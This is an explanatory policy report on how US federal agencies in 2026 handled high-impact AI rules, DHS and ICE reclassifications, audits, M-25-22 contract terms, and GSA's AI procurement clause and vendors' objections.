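The stakes are higher at DHS, which had 49 such determinations in its January inventory. One covers ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants so that ICE officers can find people to arrest. DHS argues that the tool produces only address data and that officers check each lead before they act. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls this defence a fallacy. Her objection has force if the addresses determine where officers look, because a later check cannot restore leads that the tool never produced. Checking an address may still prevent a raid on the wrong house, but that does not make the tool's influence small.

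In the July update to the DHS AI inventory, CBP lowered the classification of an identity tool for travellers and deleted its earlier record of the tool's safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). CBP gave no reason for the change, although M-25-21 normally requires one. DHS did explain why it downgraded a visa database, which it described as an advanced search function. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that "the file gets thinner" as soon as DHS decides that a system is less risky.

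ICE moved its licence plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025. It also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which were marked "in progress". ICE did not explain why the tool qualified for the exemption from the safeguards for small, temporary pilots.

The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it marked appeals as not applicable. ICE retired two high-impact tools. One had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending, and the other had screened job applicants' résumés since January. FedScoop reports no official reason for either retirement, so it is unclear whether the new rules contributed to them.

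Agencies are thus often exempting tools from the high-impact rules by reclassifying them, rather than through the waivers OMB designed for that purpose. The count of 110 does not prove evasion, since some of those tools probably never belonged in the high-impact category. But one would expect this pattern when the rules make it easier to obtain a determination that a tool is not high-impact than to obtain a waiver.

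### Shutdowns, staff cuts and human review

Shutdowns have disrupted agencies' work. There was a long one in 2025, and DHS had been under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days when FedScoop conducted its survey. Darrell West of Brookings rejected this as an excuse, because "people knew this deadline was coming up". Anex-Ries added that agencies had been working on much the same practices since March 2024. Both have a point. A shutdown could explain a delay of some weeks, but it is a weaker explanation for why ICE had not finished safeguards eight months after launching an app.

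Staffing is a more lasting problem, because agencies need people with AI skills to test systems and review impact assessments. The National Institutes of Health lost more than 4,000 employees in about a year while its AI uses rose from 82 to 124, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). Brookings counted 318 federal job advertisements for people with AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time posts from the start of 2025 to March 2026.

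In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*) reports that Rojas would let AI agents work alone only with minimal privileges, a sound risk framework and continuous monitoring. Rojas was not announcing a policy, and M-25-21 does not require a person to approve every action. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at CBP, spoke in favour of human involvement.

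The staff shortage Rojas described would also undermine many determinations that an AI system is not high-impact. DHS says ELITE is not high-impact partly because officers review its output, and the Office of Personnel Management's hiring guidance depends on similar checks. If an agency no longer has enough staff for those reviews, the AI may become a principal basis for its decisions even if the software has not changed. The agency would then have to provide the full set of safeguards while short of staff.

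### Audits and enforcement

Auditors have found the inventories unreliable before. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories. DHS's inspector general later identified 66 AI uses that the department had left out of its public reporting without formal justification. Lawsuit records described by Lawfare show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

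According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that DHS's latest AI inventory contained the required information. This is a modest test, because an agency can complete a field by writing "in progress". In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) judged in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. They considered whether the public could assess the tools' risks, which GAO's check did not address.

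GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published ten days after the deadline, covers how agencies buy AI. None of these audits tested whether the high-impact tools still running after 3 April had the required safeguards. It is also unclear whether OMB has put pressure on the late departments. FedScoop's reports from April and July mention no OMB action against them, and M-25-21 leaves enforcement largely to the agencies themselves.

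## What must an AI contract contain, and how have vendors responded?

Agencies need their vendors' help to follow the rules for high-impact AI, because they cannot properly test or assess a tool if the vendor withholds documents or access. If switching would cost too much, an agency may also keep a tool that has failed its tests. M-25-22 tells agencies what to write into their contracts to avoid these problems. It covers contracts from solicitations that agencies issue on or after 30 September 2025, except those for national security systems. It applies to older contracts only when agencies renew or extend them after that date, so an agency with years left on a contract can keep the old terms until then.

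Vought tells agencies to decide whether a product falls under the exclusion for common commercial products by asking whether the public can readily buy it and whether it has substantial purposes besides AI. A word processor that an agency buys mainly for its AI features would probably not qualify. Agencies must also consider whether some contracts should require a contractor to disclose AI that it uses on its own initiative, even though the memorandum does not otherwise cover such use.

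### Which terms are mandatory?

Agencies must include terms on some subjects "where applicable", while on others the memorandum only makes recommendations.

| Subject | What M-25-22 asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Terms that separate the government's rights from the contractor's | Must |
| Training on agency data | A permanent ban on using non-public inputs and outputs to train commercial models without explicit consent | "Should" be in agency procedures, which contracts must follow |
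| Privacy | Terms that ensure compliance with privacy rules when the AI handles personal information | Must |
| Vendor lock-in | Terms that keep the cost of switching down | Must, but the agency chooses the means |
| High-impact AI | Terms that secure M-25-21's minimum practices | Must |
| Testing | Access and time for the agency to evaluate the system regularly | Must |
| New versions | Performance standards before release, or a return to the old version | Encouraged |
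| New AI features | Notice before the vendor adds them | Should consider |
| End of the contract | A plan for transferring data and keeping access to it | Should |

The ban on training is therefore technically a recommendation, but an agency would need a good reason to leave it out of its procedures. It covers what officials type into a system and what the system returns, and it continues after the contract ends. It applies only to "publicly or commercially available" AI, so a vendor could still use the data to tune a private version for the agency. Agency procedures should also let vendors collect and keep only the information they reasonably need for the contract.

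Vought suggests that vendors help agencies avoid lock-in by passing on their knowledge, making data and models portable, giving the agency rights to code and models they produce under the contract, and being open about licensing and prices. When comparing bids, agencies can also favour open-source licences, uniform public prices and well-documented connections to other software.

M-25-22 sets stricter terms for testing. An agency that evaluates a system independently must use test data it has defined itself, and the vendor should not have access to that data, since it could tune the system to the test. An agency may instead let the vendor run the tests, but must then require results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce, if practicable. A contract also must not stop an agency from sharing the results internally, though the memo does not give agencies a comparable right to publish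 them.

Most of this was already in M-24-18, the Biden-era memorandum, which had applied to new solicitations for less than two weeks when Vought replaced it. He adopted the new high-impact category and added the preference for American products. He dropped M-24-18's call for vendors to report serious AI incidents, normally within 72 hours, and its detailed guidance on generative AI and biometrics. In M-25-22, OMB promises separate "playbooks" on those technologies. Dropping incident reporting seems the most serious change, because regular testing can miss a failure that the vendor already knows about.

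### An example: replacing a chatbot supplier

Suppose an agency wants a new supplier for the website chatbot that answers questions about its programs. The current contract dates from after September 2025 and contains all the terms above, including the recommended ones.

When an agency plans to buy a chatbot, a team with expertise in areas such as purchasing, IT, privacy and law first lists the risks and judges whether the chatbot is likely to have high-impact uses. A chatbot that explains how to apply for a benefit probably isn't high-impact. If the agency also wants the chatbot to decide applications, the agency should tell bidders in the solicitation that this use is likely to be high-impact and what documents they will need to provide for the impact assessment.

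Before choosing a supplier, the agency must test the proposed systems as far as practicable. It might test them on several hundred real questions from the public, withheld from the bidders. Transparent pricing lets the agency compare what each system would cost once many more people use it.

As soon as the agency decides not to extend the old contract, it should plan the handover with the departing supplier. Under the portability terms, that supplier provides the conversation records and reference documents in a format its successor can use. It also explains how it configured the chatbot, and the agency keeps its rights to any code the supplier wrote to connect the bot to government databases. The supplier keeps its general-purpose model because the agency did not pay to create it. The agency must then adapt and test a different model, so switching still costs money, though less than it would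 without the portability terms. The training ban prohibits the old supplier from using the public's questions to improve its next commercial model.

Under the new contract, the agency can repeat its tests regularly, for example every quarter. The vendor must announce new AI features in advance and restore the previous version if an update falls below the agreed standard.

### What is American-made AI?

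M-25-22 states that it is US policy, "consistent with applicable law", to buy American and to make the most of AI "developed and produced in the United States". It does not define those words, set a minimum share of American content, or give American bidders a price advantage. For example, it does not settle whether a model would count as American if a company trained it in Texas on Taiwanese chips, using data labelled in Kenya.

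Existing law offers little help in applying the preference for American AI. The Buy American Act of 1933 normally favours domestic goods, but Congress has exempted commercial information technology since 2004. For larger purchases, the Trade Agreements Act generally requires agencies to treat products from treaty partners, such as Japan and the EU countries, like American ones, and to refuse products from other countries, such as China. For packaged software, US customs rulings have often looked at where the developer compiles the code into a working program. For services, the test is where the provider is established. Neither test depends on where a company trained its model. An agency making a large purchase therefore usually could not reject a French model just for being French. Agencies have the most freedom to prefer American AI in small purchases and other exceptions to the trade agreements.

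GSA tried to apply the preference in its first draft of a standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft barred foreign AI components, but it repeated the memorandum's definition of "American AI Systems" and so left unclear what counts as American. The next draft replaced the ban with a preference for companies incorporated in the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Place of incorporation is easier to check, but it doesn't show where a company develops its models.

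### The GSA AI clause

That clause became the main point of dispute between vendors and the government over AI contracts. GSA based it on M-25-22, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. According to Alston & Bird, another law firm, GSA intended the clause for contracts including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies across the government use.

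GSA released the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026, after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The dispute was over the limits that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets on military uses of its AI. The draft would have made such limits hard to maintain. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* reports that it required an irrevocable licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose", which would override a vendor's own policies. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) reports that the draft also barred AI systems from refusing requests because of vendor policy, and barred vendors from training on government data.

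Contractors would also have been responsible for their own suppliers. Baker Botts imagines a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that the developer of the underlying model followed the entire clause, even though it had bought access to the model under standard online terms it could not negotiate.

After industry objected, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and rewrote the clause. The second draft, of 17 June, applied only to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed its narrower licence, protection of contractors' intellectual property, and risk-based screening of foreign ownership. Crowell & Moring also points to an exemption for trade secrets and a requirement that the government give a contractor notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending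 the contract for cause. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors still wanted further changes in July.

### What did vendors object to?

GSA received more than 75 comments by the 3 August deadline, many of them about responsibility for other companies' models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the duties in the June draft extended to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, even those with no direct government contract.

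Palantir, which offers customers other companies' models through its platform, said that holding it to the rules for models it does not control was "fundamentally flawed and irrational." It argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule and should withdraw the clause. Nvidia argued that a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may never see government data or deal with an agency, and so could not carry out the duties. It warned that the draft would shut such models out of government contracts. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models.

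The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, objected that contractors could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its developer from having people review content. The Business Software Alliance wanted the neutrality duty limited to "commercially reasonable efforts".

Palantir and Nvidia have a commercial interest in fewer duties, but their point about control is sound. A reseller cannot inspect training data that the developer keeps secret. Developers are also unable to protect data they never receive. But if the duties applied only to companies that accepted them, nobody might be responsible when an agency's model failed. A workable clause has to assign each duty to the company that can perform it.

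### The final clause

GSA released the final text in late September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its published purchasing regulation for a whole class of contracts without first completing a formal rulemaking. GSA had told its purchasing staff in April that they must follow such deviations instead of the published text. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, with another round of comments.

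According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the GSA clause applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has an LLM as a material feature. It covers LLM-enabled document and productivity tools, so it may apply to some office software that M-25-22 excludes. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only in its internal systems.

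GSA accepted much of the criticism about responsibility. It dropped the June draft's definitions of developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and a subcontractor now has duties only if it handles government data. Nvidia had asked for this, arguing that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but only has to use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. It must report a material violation within 72 hours.

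*Data and ownership.* Government data is broadly what the government submits to the model and what the model produces in response. The final text excludes technical system information and material that the contractor or a third party already owned, so a vendor's reference library does not become government data when the chatbot quotes from it. Cloud hosts and support firms may access government data only as far as the contract requires. GSA also defined "government usage context" as records that reveal how the government works. For example, a sudden rise in questions about one country could suggest a secret interest in it, even if no single question did. The definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed in July.

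*Origin of models.* Contractors do not have to pass the rules on foreign ownership and control down to open-source components or "fully open" models, whose developers publish their architecture, code, data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), Will notes that models with only published weights do not get this exemption, so GSA only partly met the request to protect open models. It is unclear how a contractor could pass the rules to someone who merely posted a model online.

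*Permitted uses.* The clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms. However, in June GSA had already dropped the March licence for any lawful purpose, so a vendor's ban on a particular use is now less likely to conflict with the clause.

The clause also fills some gaps in M-25-22. Suppose the agency in the chatbot example buys through GSA, and the new supplier later wants to replace its model. The supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one (Zava 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The agency may run its own automated tests on the chatbot as the public uses it. If a third party owns the model and decides to retire it, the supplier only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide early access to the replacement.

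When the contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and custom work, including any model weights tuned for the agency, unless the agency instructs otherwise in writing. An agency that wants to take a tuned model to another supplier must therefore request a copy before the supplier deletes it, which makes M-25-22's advice to plan the handover early more important.

### "Unbiased AI principles"

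In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must prioritise accuracy and objectivity and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to make compliance a contract requirement and to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as a summary of the model and its acceptable-use policy.

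GSA's June draft wrote these principles into the clause. It also let the government check compliance without warning, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The final clause has no ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". It keeps most of the truth-seeking principle, but contractors need only make "reasonable efforts" to meet it. They must still provide documents about the unbiased AI principles on request, and the government may test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content".

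In *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Will reported that Tillipman reacted with "Hallelujah". She considers the requirement technically and contractually unworkable, but GSA could not repeal the president's order. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose models produce content they dislike. Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks there is still some room for political pressure, but less than before.

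That worry seems justified, because the final clause lets the government suspend an LLM "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed its performance problems. GSA did set a limit of 25% of the affected order's value on what a contractor pays to remove a system after termination for cause. A vendor could still lose much more than that from a suspension if other agencies also suspended its LLM.

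Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, acknowledged "many improvements" but said several provisions could still keep companies out of the government market. PSC had asked for phased implementation and warned about the cost of compliance, but the clause took effect three weeks after its release. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond when Will asked for their views, and Microsoft declined to comment.

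### Discounts and a government-wide rule

GSA also negotiates discounts on AI through its OneGov program, but they only partly fit M-25-22's pricing advice. The memorandum suggests favouring vendors that publish uniform prices and avoid minimum spending, exclusive discounts and other incentives to concentrate purchases on one supplier. OpenAI at first charged agencies a nominal flat fee of $1 for a year. In September 2026 it switched to a discount based on usage, while deals with Anthropic and for Google's Gemini were about to expire (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*).

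Charging by usage makes it easier to see what a system costs. But an agency that builds its work around a nearly free product may find it expensive to leave when the price rises, and M-25-22 warns about this kind of dependence. GSA reduces the risk by making deals with competing vendors and negotiating longer terms. Its deal with the small company (US)AI runs until September 2028, according to *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026). The memorandum's pricing criteria are optional, so a discount that doesn't meet them does not breach it.

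The GSA clause applies only to GSA's contracts. An agency that buys AI through its own contracts must still write its own terms to implement M-25-22, so a vendor may face different wording from each agency. A common rule would have to come from the FAR Council, which maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. In April, the law firm Bradley (2026) expected the council to act. By late October, industry and legal experts were urging it to set AI standards, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). They were concerned that no federal acquisition rule covers how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, an issue that neither M-25-22's contract terms nor the GSA clause addresses.
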